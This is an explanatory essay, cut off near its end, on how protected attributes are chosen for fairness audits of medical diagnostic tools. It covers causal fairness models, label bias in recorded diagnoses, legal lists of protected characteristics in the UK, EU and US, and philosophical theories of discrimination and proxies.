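# Protected attributes in algorithmic fairness and the role of clinicians in causal models of diagnosis

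## Protected attributes, fairness audits and causal models of diagnosis

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions unjustly disadvantage some groups of people. In medicine, the decisions often come from diagnostic tools, programs that use a scan, a blood result or a whole health record to judge whether a patient has a disease. Such a tool can be accurate on average and still fail some patients far more often than others. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions in health research, describes chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in groups such as Hispanic women. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) cites an audit across many kinds of medical image that found gaps by age, sex or race in nearly all the models.

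Protected attributes are characteristics, such as age, sex and race, across which the law or public opinion expects a decision system to be fair. Health researchers also use disability, marital status, national origin and socioeconomic status. Technical work mostly takes its list from other fields, chiefly anti-discrimination law and ethics. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the choice of protected attributes as "a primitive" of the problem. "Subgroup" is a broader term for any set of patients an auditor singles out for comparison, so people with a second illness can form one whether or not the law protects them.

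A fairness audit tests whether a tool's outputs or errors differ between groups in ways that count as unfair. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual routine: the auditor picks a measure, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed threshold. In diagnosis a natural measure is sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the tool flags as ill. Write X for the attribute (x₀ for women, x₁ for men), Ŷ for the tool's output and Y for the outcome against which the auditor scores it, with 1 meaning "ill". Equal sensitivity, which the literature calls equality of opportunity, is then the condition

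P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x₀, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x₁, Y = 1)

One fairness condition requires that women and men who have the disease have the same chance of a positive result. When the condition fails, auditors report the gap between the highest and lowest group sensitivities.

Equalized odds also requires false alarms to be equally common in each group, which matters in settings such as emergency-room COVID-19 screening, where false alarms lead to needless tests. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of every group. Gao and colleagues note that this suits diagnosis badly because diseases often differ in frequency between groups. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women. An auditor can compute all of these measures from three columns of data (attribute, output and outcome) but cannot learn from them why a gap exists.

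### Comparing by an attribute and predicting from it

Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that an attribute such as sex can be used twice, first when developers build or adjust the tool and again when auditors evaluate it. An auditor who compares sensitivity in men and women has to know each patient's sex. Whether the tool receives sex as an input is a separate decision, and a tool that never receives it can still work worse for women.

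"Fairness through unawareness" is Kusner and colleagues' name for the idea that leaving out the protected attribute is enough to make an algorithm fair. This can fail because the remaining inputs can carry the same information. To measure how much of it medical images carry, Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict a patient's group from the image alone. On chest X-rays, the classifiers reached an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of at least 0.98 for sex and about 0.94 to 0.95 for white versus non-white patients. On retinal photographs, the AUC for sex was only 0.64. A chest X-ray tool could therefore recover almost all the information in a deleted "sex" field from the image.

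Including a protected attribute in a diagnostic model can be medically justified. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give the example of age and Alzheimer's disease. Age is a risk factor, so forcing a brain-scan model to ignore it would make the predictions worse. If the scan does not reveal age well, the designers may need to give the model the patient's age.

### Underlying disease and recorded diagnosis

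The formula for equal sensitivity contains Y, which in medicine is often the diagnosis clinicians recorded rather than whether the patient has the disease. The recorded diagnosis is the usual stand-in for the disease, both for training tools and for auditing them.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared recorded diagnoses with blood test results. They used UK Biobank, a research cohort that took blood from participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. Among 186,449 people, 19% of those with blood values in the diabetes range had no recorded diagnosis or treatment. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. These shares somewhat overstate missed disease, because one abnormal value is not a diagnosis and a clinician may reasonably decide not to act on a borderline result. When UK Biobank later retested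 some of the people whose anaemia was still unrecorded, only 26% were still in the anaemic range.

Recording also differed by group. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, non-white participants were more likely than white participants to have it recorded within five years (by 14 percentage points), and people in the most deprived fifth were more likely than those in the least deprived (by 11 points). Severity did not explain either difference. Correcting these data on the assumption that records always undercount disease in disadvantaged groups would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

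The choice of training label also affects how well models find undiagnosed people. When Jeong and colleagues used models to select undiagnosed people for testing, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood tests. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst of its set at detecting anaemic blood.

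### Causal graphs

It is a causal question why a recorded diagnosis differs from the patient's actual disease, and for which patients. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In diagnosing heart attacks, for example, doctors rely heavily on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* (Shah, Ferry and Mills, 2017) reports that the normal range differs between men and women, and that using a single cut-off for both may contribute to under-diagnosis in women.

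The graph for this case has an arrow from sex to troponin level and another from troponin level to recorded diagnosis. Troponin is a mediator, a variable through which the attribute affects the outcome. A direct arrow from sex to recorded diagnosis represents a doctor reading the same symptoms and blood result differently in a woman. Suppose the women who arrive with chest pain are older than the men. Age affects the diagnosis, and sex does not cause age, so age is a confounder, a variable associated with both the attribute and the outcome but not on a causal path from one to the other.

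Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that the strong assumptions in a causal diagram are its missing arrows, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. Leaving out the arrow from sex to recorded diagnosis means assuming that a patient's sex does not influence any doctor's decision.

The troponin arrow affects what hospital records show. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports a trial in 10 hospitals with 48,282 patients. The hospitals introduced a high-sensitivity test with separate cut-offs, 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men, and detected heart injury rose by 42% in women and by 6% in men. An auditor who scored a tool against the older results would have counted many women with heart injury as healthy. The newer results are also an imperfect measure of heart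 attack, because heart injury is a broader category. Among women with detected injury, the share who had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year barely changed, from 18% before the new test to 17% after.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned causal graphs into a definition of fairness for individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the patient would have received the same one had they belonged to a different group. Let Ŷ(x′) be the prediction the patient would have received had their attribute been x′, and let V be everything else on record about them. The condition is

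P(Ŷ(x) = y | X = x, V = v) = P(Ŷ(x′) = y | X = x, V = v)

for every possible prediction y and every other value x′ of the attribute.

Computing the right-hand side requires changing the patient's sex in a causal model, not just in a database. For a woman with a troponin level of 20 ng/l, the analyst first infers the background facts that would produce that level in a woman, such as the amount of heart damage, then sets sex to "male" in the model and recomputes everything downstream. Her troponin changes too, perhaps to 40. A tool that applied the men's cut-off to everyone would clear the real woman at 20 and flag her male counterpart at 40, so it would fail the test even though it never received her sex. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the general point with car insurance. If one racial group prefers red cars but drives no more dangerously, pricing by colour alone overcharges that group,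 while a model that also receives race can correct for the preference.

Counterfactual fairness depends heavily on the causal model. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) applied it to predicting deaths and long hospital stays. They amended the definition so that a patient's actual and counterfactual predictions need to match only when the outcome would also have been the same. They had to assume a causal graph, because observational data cannot in general establish whether a tool meets the criterion. Silva (2024) goes further in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, pointing out that two causal models can fit all the data and every possible experiment, yet differ on whether a given predictor is counterfactually fair. One simple way to comply, offered by Kusner and colleagues, is to predict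 only from variables that the attribute does not affect. But sex or race could influence almost every entry in a health record, so this leaves very little to predict from.

### The Standard Fairness Model

Drawing every causal arrow among hundreds of clinical variables is often impractical. Plečko and Bareinboim proposed a general graph, the Standard Fairness Model, that sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute X, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. X may affect Y directly and through W. Z may affect both W and Y and may correlate with X, but X does not cause Z. The analyst can ignore the arrows within each group, but the basic model assumes that no hidden common causes link the groups, except possibly X and Z.

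The model splits an observed gap into parts. Let Y be the recorded diagnosis, and let Y(x₁) be the diagnosis a patient would have had with the attribute set to "male". Let Y(x₁, W(x₀)) be the diagnosis with the attribute set to "male" but the mediators left at the values they would have had if the patient were female. The gap to explain is

Gap = P(Y = 1 | X = x₁) − P(Y = 1 | X = x₀)

The direct effect is

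Direct = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1) − P(Y(x₀) = 1)

This is how much more often doctors would record the disease if they took women for men while troponin and every other mediator stayed as it was. The indirect effect is

Indirect = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1) − P(Y(x₁) = 1)

Here doctors treat everyone as a man throughout, and only the mediators change, from the values typical of men to those typical of women. The spurious effect for a given value x is

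Spurious(x) = P(Y(x) = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)

It compares the rate if the whole population had attribute x with the rate among people who actually have it. The two rates differ because people with that attribute also differ in Z, for instance by being older. The parts add up exactly:

Gap = Direct − Indirect + Spurious(x₀) − Spurious(x₁)

The indirect effect has a minus sign because it is measured from men to women, while the gap is measured from women to men.

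Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the value of separating direct from indirect effects with a university where men's admission rate is 14 points above women's. If women apply more often to departments with low admission rates and the departments ignore gender, the direct effect is zero and the whole gap is indirect. If admission officers favour men and disregard department, the same 14-point gap is entirely direct. Because the direct effect is an average, it can be exactly zero even at a firm that favours men among its younger applicants and women among its older ones.

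*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal model to heart attack prediction in patients with heart disease, with the clinical record as W and race and frequency of visits as Z. In the data, the direct effect of being male was 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the indirect effect was 0.008. In the output of a model trained on those data, the direct effect was 0.073 and the indirect effect 0.153. Some of that increase probably reflects a difference in scale, since a cut-off chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity can flag far more patients than fall ill. Unawareness, meaning training without race or gender, gives a clearer test. The model trained this way was just as accurate, but its direct effect stayed above 0.05 and its indirect effect above 0.14.

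### Same records, different causes

In that study, as in most, Y was a recorded diagnosis, which matters a great deal. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, clinicians have recorded a disease in 100 of the men and 50 of the women, and a tool trained on the records reproduces those diagnoses exactly.

Men may fall ill twice as often as women, in which case the tool is right about everyone. But clinicians may instead have missed half of 100 ill women, in which case the tool flags every sick man and only half the sick women. An auditor working from the records cannot tell which is true, because in both cases the records contain 50 ill women and the tool flagged all 50, giving it perfect sensitivity for women.

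| | If the records are right | If clinicians missed 50 women |
|---|---|---|
| Men ill / flagged | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Women ill / flagged | 50 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| Sensitivity scored against the records, men and women | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| True sensitivity, men and women | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% |

The Standard Fairness Model does not resolve this by itself. With sex and recorded diagnosis as the only variables, the direct effect is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 in both columns. This effect reflects a biological difference if the records are right and missed diagnoses if they are wrong. The admissions puzzle could be resolved from the data because the university knew which department each applicant had chosen. Here the data do not include the underlying disease, which is the deciding variable.

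Switching to another measure only changes the hidden assumption. Demographic parity would show a gap of five points in both cases, which is a false alarm if men really are ill more often. Jones and colleagues make the general point that, for any dataset, it is possible to construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, with the same measure appropriate under one and inappropriate under the other. They call it a prevalence disparity when the groups truly differ in disease, and an annotation disparity when clinicians label the groups by different standards. The remedies also conflict. Lowering the cut-off for women until the tool flagged 100 of them could catch up to 50 missed patients if the disparity is in annotation, or send 50 healthy women for needless tests if it is in prevalence.

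Real diagnostic tools reproduce biases in their training records imperfectly, and how closely they do so depends on the data. In eleven pairings of an image dataset with a patient attribute, Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered labels and tested them on correct ones. Where group membership was hard to predict from the images (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models carried over what they had learned from the correctly labelled group. The more clearly the images showed group membership, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. Chest X-rays reveal age, sex and race, so classifiers trained on them are more vulnerable to this bias.

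Auditors can use evidence from outside the record, such as UK Biobank's blood tests, to decide between the explanations. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) also collected such evidence in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, where two cardiologists independently judged the diagnoses of 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks. Few audits have anything comparable, and without it the auditor must take the causal graph from clinicians, a ready-made template or an algorithm.

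## The view that law and the ethics of discrimination fix the list of protected attributes

Someone has to choose the protected attribute X before an auditor can compare groups or draw a causal graph. On one view, this is not a medical choice, because legislatures have already decided which characteristics deserve protection and the ethics of discrimination explains why. On this view, the auditor of a diagnostic tool should use the legal list unchanged.

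A list based on law and the ethics of discrimination has public authority. Whether religion deserves the same protection as sex is a question about what people owe one another. Software companies and hospital data teams have no mandate to answer it, and data cannot answer it either. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that law and morality restrict the use of race and sex even when those attributes are useful predictors. A search for attributes that carry no information would therefore not produce the legal list.

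Regulators and patients can also enforce a list. A hospital can read it before buying a tool, and a patient who suspects unfair treatment knows which grounds a regulator will consider. According to Foran's *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* (2022), British law generally allows no justification for treating someone worse directly because of a listed characteristic, apart from narrow exceptions. Treating someone worse because of their hair colour usually carries no such liability.

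Finally, a developer cannot adjust a legal list to make a system look better. If a tool works well across eight ways of dividing up patients and badly across two, a developer who may choose which five of the ten to report can leave out both bad results. Free choice can also produce false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With six comparisons it is about 26%. These arguments support any list fixed before testing, including one that doctors drew up, but a legal list has the added advantage that someone other than the developer fixed it.

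### Three legal lists

The Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination statute, lists nine protected characteristics. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list, which is not exhaustive because it begins with "such as". In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on six grounds in health programmes that receive federal money.

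| Attribute | Equality Act (UK) | EU Charter | Section 1557 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race, colour, ethnic or national origin | Yes, all under "race" | Yes, with national minorities | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Through a 2024 rule, as sex discrimination |
| Pregnancy | Yes | Not by name | Through the 2024 rule, as sex discrimination |
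| Gender reassignment or identity | Yes | Not by name | In the 2024 rule until a court removed it |
| Marriage and civil partnership | Yes | No | No |
| Language | No | Yes | Through national origin |
| Genetic features | No | Yes | No |
| Social origin, property, birth | No | Yes | No |

The lists agree on sex, race, age and disability, and published health studies mostly test three of those four. Beyond that, the list an auditor should use depends on which law applies, and sometimes on which part of it. The Equality Act's provisions on services, which include hospitals, leave out marriage and protect age only from 18, so a British audit of a children's diagnostic tool would find no protected age groups in those provisions. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Of the main EU equality directives, those on race and sex extend to healthcare, while the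 one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to employment.

### The American rule on decision support tools

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has gone furthest in applying a legal list to medical software. Its rule under Section 1557, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools". The term includes paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Providers must not discriminate through such a tool on any of the six grounds. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure one of the six, such as the race coefficients in some clinical formulas, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

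The rule's section on decision support tools is still in force in late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out the parts of the rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The same court had already blocked them in July 2024, just before the rule took effect. The decision support section is not among the struck provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026), and HHS confirmed that the rest of the rule is in force.

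A change to the rules under another statute may matter more for audits. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS regulations had long read it to cover disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another. In July 2026 HHS removed that liability with immediate effect, arguing that it pushed hospitals and others towards race-based decisions. The department will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI, and adds that individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under that statute since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is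 now uncertain whether a racial gap in a tool's errors can breach Section 1557 without intent.

The scope of "disability" also changed. *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026), a statement by the National Women's Law Center, a campaign group that opposed the change, reports that a final HHS rule narrows protection for people with gender dysphoria.

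The six words on the American list stayed the same over these two years, but the people and harms they cover changed. So a statutory list gives auditors stable headings, but the groups under them can change. A defender of the view can accept this, since a public body that answers to voters and courts should be able to change its mind, but it weakens the claim that the list is settled in advance. To decide whether a group belongs under a heading, an auditor needs some idea of why the heading is there.

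### Why an attribute belongs on a list

Foran, a legal theorist, considers four possible reasons why sex, race and religion are protected but height and hair colour are not. The reason matters in practice because many human rights treaties end their lists of protected attributes with "other status", which leaves judges to decide what else qualifies.

One proposed test for whether an attribute should be protected is immutability. In 1973 the US Supreme Court justified close scrutiny of sex discrimination partly by saying that sex, like race, is an accident of birth. Foran objects that people cannot choose their height or natural hair colour, yet neither is protected, while they can change their religion, which is protected. Some American courts have therefore adopted a looser version, which counts a trait as immutable if nobody should have to give it up. Foran thinks this is circular, because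 a judge must already know which traits deserve protection to know which ones people should not have to give up.

Another answer is group disadvantage. In *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), Tarunabh Khaitan separates a ground such as sex, which everyone has in some form, from the particular groups within it, such as women. A ground qualifies only if at least one of its groups is significantly more likely than another to suffer disadvantage that is "abiding, pervasive, and substantial". The disadvantage must correlate with the attribute but need not be caused by it. This condition explains why sex is on the list and eye colour is not. It has more trouble explaining why the law also protects men from sex discrimination, since that protection makes it harder to close the gap between men and women. Khaitan replies that the law has to be seen to be even-handed. Foran finds this reply weak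 and offers a counterexample to the condition. If Northern Ireland were as hostile as at the height of the Troubles, but Catholics and Protestants were equally well off, Khaitan's condition would leave religion unprotected there, which seems wrong.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen appeals instead to social salience. A group is salient if perceived membership in it matters to how people interact "across a wide range of social contexts". An employer who refuses to hire people with green eyes may act as badly as a racist, but on this account does not discriminate, because eye colour has almost no effect on how people interact. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that the boundary is fuzzy. Hellman's earlier book, *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, helps explain why salience matters. She argues that traits have no moral significance in themselves and acquire it from their social meaning, which is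 why a "men only" sign means something different on a bathroom door than on a courthouse door. Foran draws on both but narrows the relevant salience to the prevalence of "inequality-laden attitudes", which are dispositions to treat some people as worth less than others, whether or not anyone consciously holds them.

Salience alone is not enough, because murderers and sex offenders are also salient groups, and most people see nothing wrong in treating them differently. Foran also requires moral irrelevance, meaning that the trait has no bearing on a person's moral standing. He argues that irrelevance and salience are each necessary and together sufficient for a personal characteristic to be a ground of unlawful discrimination. Immutability and group disadvantage often accompany protected grounds, but in his view they are not what makes a characteristic protected.

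The argument is strongest against immutability, but against group disadvantage it depends partly on a doubtful factual claim. Foran objects that people of below-average intelligence are lastingly disadvantaged, so Khaitan's condition would make intelligence a protected attribute and threaten most exams and job tests. He adds that salience avoids the problem because there is little evidence of contempt for less intelligent people. But schoolchildren often insult each other's intelligence, which may be evidence of such contempt. Foran could still exclude intelligence from his list because it is relevant to many decisions, but he would then be relying on irrelevance rather than salience as the criterion.

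### What "irrelevant" means in a diagnosis

Sex and age can both matter to a diagnosis, so they seem to fit poorly with a theory that protects attributes because they are irrelevant. Foran replies that a trait can be factually relevant without being morally relevant. A shopkeeper with racist customers may lose money by hiring Black staff, so race is relevant to profits, but this is no reason to give less weight to a Black applicant's interests.

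A simple decision rule shows how the distinction works in diagnosis. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, given everything known about them. Let B be the benefit of catching the disease if it is there, and C the cost of a false alarm if it is not. Flagging the patient is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C / (B + C)

A patient's sex may properly affect p, the probability of illness. B, the benefit of catching an illness, and C, the harm of a false alarm, may also differ by sex for medical reasons, such as a treatment that works less well in one sex. But sex is morally irrelevant, so they may not differ because one patient matters less than another. If B is nine times C, the cut-off for referral is 10%. A tool that refers men at 10% and women only at 20%, with no medical reason for the difference, in effect treats the benefit of catching a woman's illness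 as four times the harm of a false alarm instead of nine.

Stated this way, irrelevance fits sex well but age less well. An 85-year-old usually has fewer years to gain from a diagnosis than a 40-year-old, and people disagree on whether that should lower B. British law leaves room for this disagreement, since a hospital may defend direct age discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The Equality Act does not offer this defence for direct discrimination by race or sex.

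The restatement also leaves the choice of fairness measure open. If ill women tend to arrive with less clear signs than ill men, a smaller share of them will pass the 10% cut-off, so sensitivity will be lower for women even though the tool gives every patient equal weight. Whether that gap is unfair depends on why the signs are less clear.

Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), raises a different worry about diagnostic tools. He defines discrimination neutrally, as treating one person less favourably than another because of some property, and traces its wrongness to disrespect. One form of disrespect is to judge people by their group instead of as individuals. In his example, a school orchestra director forgives a violinist's poor audition because she is of East Asian descent and he assumes she must be dedicated. Every diagnostic tool generalises from groups, but this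 is not enough to make it disrespectful, because Eidelson's concern is with people as autonomous agents. Assuming that patients from some ethnic group exaggerate their pain implies something about their choices or character, while reading a woman's troponin against the normal range for women does not.

### Five attributes, four theories

The table applies the theories to two attributes that are on every list and three that matter in hospitals but whose legal status is less certain. The entries are judgements, and some depend on attitudes that vary between countries.

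| Attribute | Morally irrelevant (as restated) | Strictly immutable | Socially salient (hostile or demeaning attitudes) | Lasting group disadvantage | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes, for women | On all three lists |
| Age | Mostly; disputed where remaining years count | Yes, though it changes for everyone | Yes | Doubtful | On all three lists |
| Obesity | Yes, unless people are to blame for their weight | No, but hard to change | Yes | Probably | On no list; sometimes a disability |
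| Limited English | Yes | No | Often, through attitudes to migrants | Yes | EU Charter as language; US as national origin |
| Being on dialysis | Yes | No; a transplant can end it | Weakly | Yes | Normally a disability |

Strict immutability performs worst as a criterion. It includes sex and age but excludes the other three attributes, although the law covers most of them in some way. Group disadvantage includes dialysis and limited English, but age is less clear, because Colm O'Cinneide, a legal scholar whom Foran cites, doubts that age groups suffer the stable disadvantage that Khaitan's condition requires.

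Sex, age and, in many countries, limited English meet both of Foran's conditions. Obesity probably does too, though Foran leaves weight open and says that judges in borderline cases need sociological evidence about attitudes. The law has been more cautious about obesity. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Danish childminder's case, that EU employment law has no general ban on obesity discrimination, but that obesity can amount to a disability if it hinders a person's working life for a long time.

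Dialysis is an awkward case for this view. People on dialysis often have raised troponin without a heart attack, so a tool that relies on troponin may well serve them badly. Yet few people hold any attitude towards dialysis patients as such, and on Foran's conditions dialysis would not be a ground in its own right. It is protected as a form of disability. That works in court, where one patient brings one complaint, but not in an audit that compares only the groups the law names. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ill patients with disabilities, 50 of whom are on dialysis, and the tool catches 90% of the others and 40% of those on dialysis. Its sensitivity for disabled patients is (855 + 20) / 1,000, or 87.5%, so the auditor sees almost nothing wrong. The law allows an auditor to check subgroups of disabled patients separately, but the list does not require it.

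### Protected attributes as stipulations

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) accept in *What Is Fairness?* that no fact about the world makes an attribute protected. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. People differ in countless ways, so deciding who counts as equal for a given purpose is always a normative stipulation. In their framework, society must answer three questions: what makes people equal for the task at hand, which attributes (if any) are protected, and how treatment should depend on the answer to the first question.

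In their notation, a person's treatment is t = s(w), where w is the measure of task-specific equality, which they call worthiness, and s is a function that never falls as w rises. In diagnosis, w would be the patient's probability of disease. Without protected attributes, w is the real probability, π. If sex had no effect on π, treating a man and an otherwise identical woman differently would be "descriptively unfair", because it treats equals unequally. If sex does affect π, different treatment is descriptively fair. But if sex is declared protected, the same treatment becomes "normatively unfair", because society has decided that differences due to sex must not count.

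Worthiness then becomes ψ, the person's probability of the outcome in a fictitious, normatively desired world where the protected attribute has no direct or indirect causal effect on it. Counterfactual fairness changes the patient's sex and keeps the real world's causal laws, whereas Bothmann and colleagues keep the patient's sex and delete the causal arrows that lead from it to the outcome. Since data from this fictitious world can't be collected, they approximate it by "warping" real data. For example, someone at the 5th percentile of a variable within their own group is given the reference group's 5th-percentile value.

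This method works well for troponin. A woman at the 95th percentile for women would receive the level of a man at the 95th percentile for men, so one cut-off would serve both. The method fails when applied to the disease itself. Suppose a disease affects 30 in 10,000 women and 10 in 10,000 men for biological reasons, and a scan result is 50 times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who do not. After that result, the real probability of disease is about 13% for a woman and 5% for a man. In a fictitious world where sex has no effect and men are the reference group, it is 5% for both. If doctors refer patients at 10%, a tool trained in that world will fail to refer women who should be referred. If women are the reference group, the tool will instead send men for needless tests. The framework needs an additional rule for choosing the reference group.

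Bothmann and colleagues developed their framework around predictions of reoffending, where removing every effect of ethnicity has more appeal. The framework offers two ways to avoid removing every effect of sex from this diagnosis. Society could decline to protect sex for this particular task, but then the list of protected attributes varies by task and is not fixed in advance. Or designers could remove only the effects that run along unfair paths. Bothmann and colleagues reject this second option because they think many current laws require the removal of all effects, though they allow that the law may change. Their reading of the law fits poorly with medicine, where few would call separate troponin cut-offs for women discrimination. An auditor can infer from an anti-discrimination list that the tool must serve women as well as men, but it does not follow that the tool should ignore the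 effects of sex on disease.

### Groups that the law does not name

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that legal lists of protected attributes miss many of the people whom algorithms disadvantage. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) points out that algorithms sort people into groups that no legislature thought of, such as dog owners or "sad teens", and into groups that match no everyday concept, such as people who scroll quickly through a web page. An algorithm can disadvantage loan applicants for scrolling quickly, and discrimination law does not protect them unless fast scrollers overlap enough with a protected group.

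Wachter's argument is a version of the immutability theory. If judging people by race or sex is wrong partly because they cannot change these traits, then judging them by algorithmic group is wrong for the same reason. People do not know that they belong to these groups or what the criteria are, and the criteria may change before the next decision. The trait might be easy to change in principle, but in practice the person cannot change it, which Wachter calls artificial immutability. She concludes that discrimination law should protect such groups. A medical equivalent might be a sepsis tool that scores patients partly on the hour at which a nurse ordered their blood test. A patient admitted at night could get a worse prediction and have no way to find out.

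On Foran's theory, disadvantaging fast scrollers or people whose blood was tested at night is arbitrary but not discriminatory, because nobody despises them. John Gardner, another legal philosopher, holds that people owe one another no general duty to be rational, and a law against every arbitrary distinction would apply to almost every private decision.

In medicine, this reply only half succeeds. Hospitals owe their patients reasonable care, so an arbitrary distinction that leads to a missed diagnosis can be a legal wrong whether or not anyone calls it discrimination. Negligence law and medical device regulation already cover the harm, at least on paper, so adding algorithmic groups to the list is less urgent. But an audit confined to the list would overlook failures for which the hospital is responsible. Wachter's proposal is also hard to put into practice, because nobody can list in advance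 a group that exists only inside one version of a model. An auditor would have to find such groups by searching the model's errors, which is a different way of choosing attributes.

### When one trait stands in for another

Hellman (2025) asks which traits connected with a protected attribute the law should treat like the attribute itself when a tool uses them. This question remains even if everyone accepts the list of protected attributes.

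She sorts the existing answers into three types. On a statistical account by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a trait is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose an insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the disease, so it is a proxy. The account works less well for postcodes in lending. Many people regard postcodes as a proxy for race, but postcodes would predict repayment even among people of the same race because they also track wealth.

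Historical accounts, such as the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's, handle postcodes better, because past discrimination explains who lives in a given postcode. They probably miss the Facebook group, which did not arise from injustice. US constitutional law uses an intentional account. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. On this account, machine learning systems would contain almost no proxies, since nobody instructs the systems to find them.

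Each account matches one use of the word, and Hellman sees no way to choose between them as descriptions. She proposes asking instead when a trait ought to be treated as if it were the protected attribute. The answer depends on why the law protects race and on what it means to discriminate "because of" race. That phrase could mean that race was the decision-maker's own reason, or that it was a cause of the decision, whether or not anyone noticed. Whether race can be a cause at all is also contested.

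Her own view combines the causal reading with her theory that protected traits are those whose use is especially likely to demean. Marking down job applicants who attended Wellesley, a women's college, counts as using sex, because excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. A university's preference for students whose parents had no degree does not count as using race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black students. Postcodes are a close case, and plausibly a proxy for race, because the history of racial exclusion from lending is widely known and affects what using them expresses.

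Troponin is an easy case because it is not a proxy for sex under any of the accounts. Sex affects troponin levels, but troponin predicts heart injury within each sex, no injustice explains the difference, nobody uses it to pick out women, and reading it demeans no one. Insurance status is harder. Suppose a tool rates uninsured patients as less likely to have a disease because they have had fewer tests. Under the historical account, insurance status may well be a proxy for race in the United States. Under the intentional account it is not, and under Hellman's the answer depends on what people take the use of insurance status to express. Hellman's approach does make some disputes over definition less pressing. An employer who rejects wheelchair users is treating disability as a reason, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it, and the same is true of a hospital tool that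 penalises patients for being on dialysis.

The law has usually avoided the proxy problem through disparate impact claims, in which a complainant need not show that a variable is a proxy for race, only that using it harms one racial group more. The provider must then justify using it. Title VI no longer allows such claims in HHS programmes. The rule on decision support tools does not fully replace them because its duty to look for risky tools, read literally, applies to those with inputs that measure a listed attribute. A chest X-ray classifier has no such input, although Jones and Glocker could predict from X-rays with high accuracy whether a patient was white. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to that classifier. But if the classifier misses more disease in Black patients and nobody intended this, the gap is evidence of a violation under Title VI and no longer a violation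 in itself.

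## The view that attributes should be chosen by where a medical tool fails

On a rival view, the groups in a fairness audit should vary from tool to tool, because tools fail for different reasons. These reasons often have little to do with the attitudes that discrimination law targets. A diagnostic tool may have learned from few patients like the one being tested, a treatment may have changed what a blood result means, or one scanner may produce poorer images than another.

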